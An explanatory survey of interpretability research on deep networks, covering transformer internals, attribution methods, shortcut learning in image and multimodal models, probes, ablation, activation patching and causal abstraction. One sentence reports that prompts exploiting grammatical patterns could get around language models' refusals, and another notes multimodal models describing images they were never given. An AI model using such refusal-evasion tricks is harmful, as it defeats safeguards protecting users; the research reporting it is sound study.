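# What interpretability research has established about how deep networks use their inputs

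## Training data, prompts and the parts of a network

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what neural networks learn and how they arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations, arranged in layers, with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. People design the procedure that adjusts the weights but don't choose the individual weights or, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Most interpretability research concerns language models, which predict how a text continues.

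The text that a user gives such a model is called the prompt. When the prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the company Anthropic released in October 2024, continues with "Austin". Neither "Texas" nor "Austin" appears in the prompt, so the answer must depend partly on the text on which Anthropic trained the model. It must also depend on the prompt, since a city in another state would require a different answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this prompt as their first example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked whether the model works out the state and then the capital, or whether it had memorised a similar sentence during training.

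### Two kinds of input

Training data affects the output only by way of the weights. Training starts from random weights and a very large body of text. At each point in the text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and the training procedure computes a penalty, the loss:

$$L = -\log p(\text{the token that actually comes next})$$

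If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.7; at 0.01 it is about 4.6. The procedure then works out, for every weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight were slightly larger. This quantity is the gradient, and each weight moves a small step against it:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $w$ is one weight and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. This method is called gradient descent, and in practice each step averages the gradient over many passages. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim of training as making the text as probable as possible under the model, which is equivalent to minimizing this loss over the whole text. Developers usually then train the model on conversations and on ratings of its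 answers, and these stages also use gradients to change the weights.

Training on a web page that says Austin is the capital of Texas changes a great many of the model's weights by tiny amounts. Later pages change the same weights again, so the first page leaves no separate record in the model.

A prompt leaves the weights unchanged. It changes only the activations, the numbers that the network computes during a forward pass, which is one run from input to output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the learned weights as implementing an algorithm that transforms activations step by step until they yield an output. If "Oakland" replaces "Dallas" in a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the same weights lead to "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Even when a model seems to learn a new task from examples in its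 prompt, the learning has to happen in the activations.

The prompt and the training data produce the answer "Austin" together, so it makes little sense to ask what share comes from each. Researchers can ask how the answer would change if one of them were different. Testing a change to the prompt takes little compute, because they only have to change a word and run the model again. To find out what the model would answer had it never seen a certain page, they would strictly have to train it again without that page. This takes so much compute that with large models they mostly have to estimate the result.

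### From tokens to logits

Nearly all the language models in this research are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer handles the Dallas prompt as follows.

A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, roughly ten in this case. The model then looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. Both occurrences of "the" get the same row, and word order enters separately, through information about position. Each token position now has its own vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original embedding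 and the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer's output stays in the vector unless a later layer cancels it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper of July 2026, compares the residual stream to a shared memory. At the first layer the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position, and by the last layer it encodes the model's prediction of the next token.

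A single layer updates the vector like this:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \text{attention}(x) + \text{MLP}(x + \text{attention}(x))$$

The vector at one position is $x$ when it enters the layer and $x_{\text{new}}$ when it leaves. The term $\text{attention}(x)$ is the combined output of the layer's attention heads and, despite the notation, it depends on the vectors at earlier positions as well as on $x$. The MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") is a layer of neurons whose input is the vector after the attention heads' output has been added. The equation leaves out layer normalisation, which in current models rescales the vector to a standard size before each of the two steps. Elhage and colleagues also ignore it, on the grounds that it merges into the neighbouring weights apart from a scaling factor. That factor varies from one vector to the next, so the equation is slightly idealised.

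Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information from one position to another. At position $i$, a head computes

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} \, x_j W_V W_O$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and the attention weights $a_{ij}$ are positive numbers that add up to 1. The head obtains the attention weights by comparing $x_i$ with each $x_j$ through two other learned matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separable jobs: $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine where the information comes from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies and in what form it arrives. Each head works with a small slice of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions.

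This constrains how the model can get to "Austin". The prediction comes from the vector at the last token, "is", which starts out as only the embedding of "is". Everything about Dallas, states and capitals has to reach it through attention heads. Because the sum runs only over the current and earlier positions, the vector at "capital" can't receive any information about Dallas, which comes later in the sentence. The first position where the model can combine information about the two is "Dallas".

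The MLP layer processes each position separately:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = g(x W_{\text{in}}) \, W_{\text{out}}$$

Each neuron has one column of $W_{\text{in}}$ and one row of $W_{\text{out}}$. The column acts as a pattern detector because its dot product with $x$ is large when $x$ matches it. The function $g$ turns that number into the neuron's activation, typically by suppressing negative values. The neuron then multiplies its row of $W_{\text{out}}$ by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

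After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "is" by the unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

where $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. "Austin" comes out on top. Since the final vector is a sum, Ferrando and colleagues can split the logit of any token into direct contributions from each attention head, each MLP layer and the original embedding. These contributions are useful but easy to over-read. A head that carries "Dallas" to the last position may add next to nothing to the logit of "Austin" and still supply what a later layer needs.

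Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers, in which the embedding feeds directly into the unembedding. At best, such a model can store how often each token follows each other token in the training data, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Given the Dallas prompt, it could predict only words that commonly follow "is". This is about the simplest case of training data shaping weights, and any use of context beyond the current token has to come from the layers.

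Researchers first worked out many of these ideas in image networks, mostly convolutional ones. A convolutional network takes in a grid of pixels instead of tokens and applies the same small block of weights at every place in the image. At the end it scores categories, such as breeds of dog, whereas a language model scores tokens.

### Features and circuits

Engineers build heads, neurons and layers into networks, but an explanation may be easier to state in terms of other parts. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed two other units in *Zoom In*, after a long study of the image network InceptionV1.

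Olah and colleagues define a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning one number for each input, and suggest that a network's meaningful features correspond to directions in the space of a layer's activations. If $v$ is such a direction and $x$ the activations, the strength of the feature is $v \cdot x$. The direction may coincide with a single neuron. InceptionV1, for example, has neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Other neurons respond to unrelated things, such as one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues suspect that networks spread features over several neurons to fit in more features, and they call this superposition.

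Researchers have never quite settled on a meaning for "feature". Ferrando and colleagues reserve the word for properties of the input that a human can interpret, and Lindsey and colleagues admit that their own notion "remains fuzzy". In most of the research, it means a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction.

A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them that together carry out an identifiable computation. In a middle layer of InceptionV1, a car-detecting neuron receives input from window features in the upper part of its receptive field and wheel features in the lower part. Circuits described in transformers often connect whole attention heads and MLP layers instead. Olah and colleagues value circuits because claims about them can be proved wrong, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when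 its weights change.

### Three strengths of claim

If a researcher reports that the model "represents Texas" while it processes the Dallas prompt, that could mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence.

It could mean that the information is present in the activations. To check, the researcher trains a probe, a small classifier, to predict the state from the activations for many different cities, and tests it on cities left out of its training. If the probe succeeds, the state is decodable, but that doesn't show whether later layers use it. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) treats confusing decodability with mechanism as one symptom of the field's general tendency towards false positives.

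To support the stronger claim that the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced a model's features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

The strongest claim is that the network runs a stated algorithm, here "find the state, then find its capital". The swap shows that the features for Texas matter, but it does not by itself establish the algorithm, because other routes to the answer may operate at the same time. Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut alongside the two steps. For interventions that replace activations, *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists the assumptions behind such an inference: that the chosen components cover every causal pathway, that the replacement does not activate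 a dormant parallel circuit, and that the measured behaviour reflects the property in question. Published studies often leave these assumptions unstated.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make similar distinctions using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a particular case. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, refusal can be decoded from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the intervention works under the tested conditions. Neither finding shows that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that it will still work on new prompts written to get around it. A claim about an algorithm is stronger than both findings, because it implies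 what would happen on inputs and under interventions that nobody has tried. Joshi and colleagues find that papers often make claims at a higher level of the scheme than their evidence supports.

Most of the evidence for the strongest kind of claim concerns small parts of networks. Olah and colleagues inferred a method of detecting curves from the weights of curve detectors, then set all the weights of a replacement by hand to follow that method. The replacement behaved much like the original, but they did not rule out that the original neurons occasionally respond to something else.

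### How the field developed

Researchers were examining what networks represent as early as the 1980s, but the current work grew out of the deep image networks of the 2010s. Some early researchers explained particular decisions with saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the output. Others made pictures of what individual filters respond to. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus found that filters in the early layers of an image network respond to edges and those in deeper layers to more complex patterns. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to find many kinds of linguistic information in the activations of language networks, which raised the question of what the presence of information proves. The work on InceptionV1 turned attention from single decisions to mechanisms that a network uses across many inputs, an approach now known as mechanistic interpretability.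 Elhage and colleagues applied it to transformers in 2021, starting with models of at most two layers. They left out MLP layers because they had made much less progress with them. By mid-2024, other groups were applying sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few features, to models with billions of weights. The Dallas study followed in March 2025.

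## Which parts of an input an output depends on

Swapping "Dallas" for "Oakland" showed that the model's answer depends on that word. Attribution methods extend this kind of test to a whole input by scoring each word of a prompt, or each pixel of an image, for its effect on one chosen output, such as the logit of "Austin". With images, researchers usually display the scores as a saliency map, in which the highest-scoring pixels are brightest.

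### Scoring pixels and words

Deletion, also called occlusion, is the most direct method. A researcher covers a patch of the image or removes a word, runs the model again and records how far the output falls. This requires no access to the weights or activations, but it can mislead. If two words carry the same information, removing one may change nothing. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, warn that the output may also fall only because the altered image, with a grey square in it for example, is unlike anything in the training data.

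Gradients take less computation, because a single backward pass through the network gives a score for every pixel. Researchers take the gradient of the output with respect to the input, rather than with respect to the weights as in training. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so with language models researchers take the gradient with respect to each token's embedding. They often multiply the embedding by its gradient, one of the methods that *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) tests on six models.

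A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the input, so it can miss a feature that the output depends on. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that computes $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$. They compare the input $x = 2$ with a baseline of $x = 0$, which represents the absence of the feature. Going from the baseline to the input raises the output from 0 to 1. But the function is flat above 1, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, even though the feature caused the entire change in output.

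Their own method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and multiplies it by the distance covered:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the example, the point on the line is $2\alpha$. The slope there is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches ½ and 0 afterwards, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by $2 - 0$ gives a score of 1, the full change in output. With several inputs, the scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral well enough.

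The result depends on the baseline, which for images is often all black. The factor $x_i - x'_i$ then gives every black pixel a score of zero, even if the object in the picture is black.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the same total differently. The method switches the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages over every possible order. Take $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. Whichever feature is switched second produces the whole change, so each gets ½. Integrated gradients gives 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$, since $x_1$ is the smaller of the two all along the line from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference for either answer is somewhat subjective. An image of 10,000 pixels has far too many orders to average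 over exactly, so SHAP, the best-known method of this family, approximates the average.

Sundararajan and colleagues defended integrated gradients with axioms, conditions that any reasonable score should meet. They claimed that only integrated gradients meets all of them, but other researchers later found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, proved that within a certain class of methods, integrated gradients is the only one that meets each of four other sets of axioms. Users still have to decide whether the axioms fit their question.

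### Watermarks, padding and texture

The best-known success of saliency maps comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two image classifiers with similar accuracy on a standard dataset. The paper used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the pixels by passing it back through the layers. One classifier, an older design based on image statistics rather than a deep network, relied on the lower left corner of the picture for many of its "horse" answers. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag, a kind of watermark, in that corner. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's "horse" score, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

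The deep network responded to the horse and rider, and removing the tag barely changed its output. But when Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped its maps by similarity, they found that it used a different shortcut for some aeroplanes, recognising them by the padding, the strips added at the borders to make each image square. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and changing its style strongly affected the output.

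Test accuracy could not reveal the reliance on tags, because the test photographs had the same tags as the training photographs. Researchers call such behaviour "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), the horse was reading the questioners' faces. In both image examples, the maps only suggested a shortcut, and editing the images provided the evidence that the classifier used it.

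In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) relied on edited images alone. They made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, chose it 22.1% of the time. When the researchers retrained the same design on images repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category, it chose the shape 81% of the time. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training data.

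Later work disputes what the experiment measured. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the borrowed texture filled the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the image. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) shows that removing the texture from only the background raises a network's shape score. Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time. They cut images into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a coarse grid to disrupt global shape and a fine grid to disrupt local shape. To suppress texture, they smoothed surfaces. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each network kept.

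| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (newer convolutional network) | 95% | 65% | 93% |
| CLIP (transformer trained on images with captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% |

On these figures, even the old ResNet-50 depended mainly on local shape. But the researchers found that a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half of the texture signal, so removing all the texture might have reduced performance more. The same design depended more on colour when they trained it on medical images, and more on texture when they trained it on satellite images.

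Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both approaches. They found that when convolutional networks could give any category as an answer, their answers matched the shape in only 4% of the original conflict images and the texture in 21%, so most matched neither. The ratio that Geirhos and colleagues reported leaves those answers out, so it would be identical for a network that recognised 8% of shapes and 2% of textures and one that recognised 80% and 20%. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still finds a texture preference in standard vision networks on conflict tests, and finds that adding language to their training shifts them towards shape. The 2018 result is much stronger evidence about which cues some networks favour when cues conflict than about which cues they need to recognise ordinary photographs.

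### Shortcuts in multimodal models

Models that take both images and text can use shortcuts in the text. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu et al., 2025) tested six models on medical questions with and without the accompanying images. On 175 questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer from the text alone, GPT-5 scored 66% with the image and 38% without it, while guessing would score 20%. GPT-4o scored only 3% without the image because it usually declined to answer.

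Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found that four leading models of 2025 kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were missing. The models often described the missing images in detail, including diseases in X-rays they had not been given. To test how well a model could answer from the questions alone, the researchers trained a small text-only model on a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared, and radiologists by more than 10% on average.

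These results are damaging for the benchmarks, but they don't show that a model ignores an image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that the output alone cannot settle this, because an answer based on the picture may look the same as one based on the wording. Swapping the image is more informative. For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues substituted an image that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, which they interpret as a sign of brittle associations. But a model that ignored the image would have kept its previously correct answers, which were now wrong. These figures imply that GPT-5 switched from the old correct answer to the new one on at least 35% of the questions. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a similar result for objects shown in an unexpected colour. Models named the colour in the picture, rather than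 the one language would suggest, for 64 to 79% of clear images.

Training can reduce invented answers. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), the ten base models answered 45–88% of the time when given a blank or unrelated image before special training, and 3–18% of the time after. The remaining failures came from images of the right kind that belonged to another question. The trained models also declined some questions whose images were valid.

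Other shortcuts persist when the right image is present. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 kinds of misleading association, and the best of 15 models answered 37.1% of the questions correctly. The questions started from GPT-4o's errors, so this figure is weak evidence of how often such failures occur in ordinary use. Text-only models have shortcuts too. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models treated the grammatical pattern of a sentence as a cue to its subject area, and that prompts exploiting this could get around refusals.

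### Sanity checks

A saliency map can look convincing without depending much on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared maps before and after replacing the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. It also compared maps from networks trained on correct labels with maps from networks trained on shuffled ones. A map that stays the same after all the trained weights are replaced can't explain what the network learned.

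Plain gradients passed both checks, as did GradCAM, which scores regions of the image using gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed. It discards negative gradients during the backward pass and produces sharp, attractive maps, but these hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no learning. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible in its maps after the weights in several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative scores disappeared almost immediately. The outline remained partly because the method multiplies gradients by the pixel values, so the image itself appears in the map.

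Defenders of the methods replied that the check is itself flawed. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the original images usually contained one centred object, which even a random network may pick out. They built tasks with more than one object in view and a known correct region, such as pairs of pictures where only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the check on these tasks. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that a map of pure noise scores very well on a common version of the check, because the noise is different on each run. They also found that guided backpropagation was better than plain and integrated gradients at identifying regions that changed the output when blurred. In networks with connections that skip layers, randomising one layer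 can leave much of the output intact, and a faithful map should then change little.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by the check, but they don't justify a map that stays the same whatever the network has learned. Both replies accept that an explanation has to depend on the model.

### Impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, raise a more basic problem, which a small extension of the earlier example makes visible. Consider three functions:

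$$f_1(x) = \min(x, 1), \qquad f_2(x) = x/2, \qquad f_3(x) = \min(x, 3 - x)$$

All three outputs equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at $x = 2$, so any complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in each case. But increasing $x$ slightly from 2 leaves the first output unchanged, raises the second and lowers the third.

The theorem generalises this. Suppose a user has to decide from the scores alone between two hypotheses about the model near $x$, such as "increasing this feature raises the output" and "increasing it lowers the output". Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the probabilities of deciding correctly when the first or the second is true, each for the least favourable model. Then

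$$p_0 + p_1 \le 1$$

which is no better than tossing a coin. The result holds under three conditions. The method must be complete and linear, where linear means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP both qualify. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. And the possible models must be varied enough to behave identically near $x$ and differently further away, as ordinary neural networks can. The theorem does not cover linear models, for which most methods give the right answer, or plain gradients, which are reliable for sufficiently small changes.

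A trained network is not the worst-case model, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in nearly all of these experiments. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image test was severe because it evaluated single pixels, whereas people usually read a saliency map by region.

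Integrated gradients correctly divides the change in output from the baseline among the input's features, but it is a mistake to read those scores as a forecast of what a small edit would do. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the edits and running the model instead. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to tell with over 90% reliability, and no false alarms, whether a model is sensitive to ten watermark pixels.

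Strongly correlated inputs cause another problem for feature rankings, because equally good models may rely on different features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no complete ranking can then be both faithful to each model and stable across models. Averaging over many models restores stability but makes the ranking less faithful.

Researchers often test attribution scores for language models by deleting parts of the input. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) blanked out the sentences of a prompt from the highest score to the lowest and tracked the probability of the original output, which should fall quickly if the scores are good. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that such tests can remove more information for one method than for another, and corrects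 for the difference. Agreement between methods cannot replace testing them. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied several attribution methods to the features of a sparse autoencoder and compared the scores with the effects of changing those features directly. How well the methods agreed with each other did not track how well they agreed with the measured effects. The methods could detect words added to change the sentiment of a text, but could not locate words that had been removed.

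### What a score leaves open

If a researcher confirms the score for part of an input by editing that part, this establishes that the output depends on it, for that prompt or image and that kind of edit. This is enough for many purposes. For example, the source tags can be removed from the horse classifier's training data without knowing how the classifier processed them.

A high attribution score for "Dallas" does not explain how a model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin". We would expect that score whether the model first works out the state or recalls a memorised sentence about Dallas and Austin. More accurate scores would not help. Integrated gradients, for example, is designed to satisfy an axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance, which requires that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same scores, however differently they compute it.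 A network that looks up each city's state capital in a single step and one that finds the state first could therefore have identical scores for every word of every prompt. The two networks differ in their activations, and researchers have to intervene on those to tell them apart.

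## Testing explanations by intervening on internal activity

If a network computes the state before the capital, its activations should encode "Texas" before they encode "Austin". Researchers usually look for the encoded state with a probe. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes the activation vector $x$ at one layer and position, gives each state $k$ a score $w_k \cdot x + b_k$, and picks the state with the highest score.

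Even if the probe predicts the correct state for new cities, the network may go directly from Dallas to Austin without using Texas as an intermediate step. Each state has its own capital, so a probe can predict "Texas" from activations that encode only "Austin".

A sufficiently flexible probe can also learn the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in a vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it. A probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label. Some popular probes did this well, so their high accuracy on real grammatical labels was weaker evidence that the network encoded grammar. They recommended judging a probe by the gap between its accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the random-label control task.

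A probe may also find information that no later component uses. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) removed grammatical information from a language model's activations in *Amnesic Probing* and measured how much its word predictions worsened. How accurately a probe detected a property was a poor guide to how much removing that property worsened the predictions.

### Ablation and patching

Ablation removes a component's contribution while keeping the weights fixed and recomputing everything downstream. Three common methods differ in what they substitute for the component's output. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many prompts, and resampled ablation uses its output on one other prompt.

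The choice of replacement value matters because later layers may depend on a contribution that carries no information about the prompt. Suppose a head adds roughly the same vector to the residual stream for every prompt. Zero ablation removes that vector and may badly disrupt the model, while mean ablation changes almost nothing. The advantage of resampling is that it gives each component an output it actually produces on some prompt, but the combination of outputs across the network may still be one that no prompt produces.

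Activation patching uses two prompts chosen to differ in one respect. The standard test case is indirect object identification, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John". Researchers often measure the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which ignores anything that raises both logits equally.

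Say this logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, which makes "Mary" about 20 times as probable as "John", and −1 on the corrupted prompt. The researcher now runs the corrupted prompt again but replaces the output of one attention head with its output from the clean run. All later components recompute. If the logit difference rises to 2, the head has restored

$$\frac{2 - (-1)}{3 - (-1)} = \frac{3}{4} = 75\%$$

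of the effect. It would be a mistake to conclude that the head does three quarters of the work. If two heads can each supply the same information, restoring either may recover the whole effect, and the percentages then add up to 200.

The swap can also go the other way, with a corrupted activation placed in the clean run. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, define the two effects of a set of components $M$ as

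$$\text{noising} = Y(a, M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')), \qquad \text{denoising} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a', M(a'))$$

where $a$ is the clean prompt, $a'$ the corrupted one, and $Y(a, M(a'))$ the output on $a$ when $M$ takes the values it has on $a'$. Noising tests whether the components are necessary and denoising whether they are sufficient to bring the behaviour back. With two interchangeable heads, noising one of them shows no effect. With two heads that are both needed, noising either destroys the behaviour, while denoising either restores nothing.

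The corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can detect. In the example above, both prompts begin with "When Mary and John", so a head that only records which names appear there has the same output in both runs, and patching it changes nothing. If the corrupted prompt named two other people instead, patching that head would have an effect. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the choice of corrupted prompt largely defines the task. If that prompt contains a random name, the experiment is about how the model prefers the right name to a random one, rather than how it works out who received the apple.

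### Backup components

Wang and colleagues found a group of "name mover" heads in GPT-2 small that attend to the right name and copy it to the output. When they ablated these heads, performance fell much less than expected, because other heads that had contributed little before took over. McGrath and colleagues described the same kind of self-repair in 2023 and called it the Hydra effect.

This can reverse a ranking. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored the two groups of heads by ordinary noising, the backup heads got 0.74 and the primary name movers got 0.14. They compare the problem to a puzzle from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later, so by a simple counterfactual test her throw made no difference.

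The philosophers solve this by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues do the same with networks, holding some downstream components at their values from the original run so that those components can't compensate. The primary heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60, averaged over different choices of what to hold fixed. But the correction doesn't always help. When they used it to search for circuits, holding all the downstream components fixed lowered every score on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it made the circuits more specific to their task but worse on the other two measures.

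### Paths and directions

Patching a head changes what every later component receives from it. Path patching changes only what one chosen component receives from the head, while the others still receive the original output. This can show, for example, that one head affects the answer through a particular later head. The result depends on which other paths the researcher freezes.

Steering leaves the components alone and adds a vector to the residual stream:

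$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha v$$

The direction $v$ is often the average difference between activations on two sets of prompts, such as polite and rude ones, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Later layers recompute as usual. If the text becomes more polite, the direction can cause politeness. This doesn't show that the model normally produces polite text this way, because a large $\alpha$ can push activations well outside their normal range. The evidence is stronger if a small $\alpha$ also works, if random directions of the same length have no such effect, and if removing the direction makes the text less polite on prompts that normally produce polite text.

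Patching a direction has a less obvious problem, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda described in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Imagine a layer with two activations. The first is 1 for cities in Texas and −1 for cities in California, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0, but would change the output if it were anything else. A researcher patches the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ from a Texan prompt into a Californian one:

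$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\, v = (0, 1)$$

The output changes because the patch converts a difference that the network ignores into activity on a dormant pathway. This can be mistaken for evidence that the network uses the state through $v$. Makelov and colleagues found examples in GPT-2 models, both on the names task and in the recall of facts. One check is to patch only the part of the direction that later layers can read. In the example that part is 0 for both prompts, so the effect disappears. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion also rejects explanations that most researchers would accept, and attributed the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Even so, the check takes little work, and passing it makes a result more credible.

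### Testing a whole algorithm

Unlike these experiments, causal scrubbing requires a complete hypothesis about what the network computes. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced it in 2022 to test a hypothesis's claims about what is irrelevant. For example, if some activations encode only the state, swapping the activations for Dallas and Houston should not change the answer "Austin". The method makes all the swaps the hypothesis permits, at random and throughout the network, and measures how much of the model's performance remains. A good score does not prove the hypothesis, since a vaguer one permits fewer swaps and is easier to satisfy.

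Interchange interventions test whether swapping activations between two inputs changes a network's answer in the way a proposed algorithm predicts. They belong to a framework called causal abstraction, in which the researcher writes the algorithm as a small causal model and matches each of its variables to part of the network's activations. Mueller and colleagues give the example of addition with a carried 1. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry but 30 + 47 does not, so an algorithm that used the carry value from 30 + 47 while adding 17 + 25 would answer 32 instead of 42. The researcher swaps the matching activations in the network and checks whether it answers 32. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

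A variable can be spread across several neurons or heads. Distributed alignment search allows for this by learning a rotation of the activation space, so that the variable can occupy any set of directions. It trains the rotation to make the predicted swaps succeed. In the benchmark this was generally the best method, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, it matched the position of the right answer in multiple-choice questions with up to 91% accuracy, but it reached only 65% for the carry, even at the best layer. In Gemma-2-2B, no method did better than chance for the carry. The models may have no such variable, or may encode it in a form that a rotation can't isolate.

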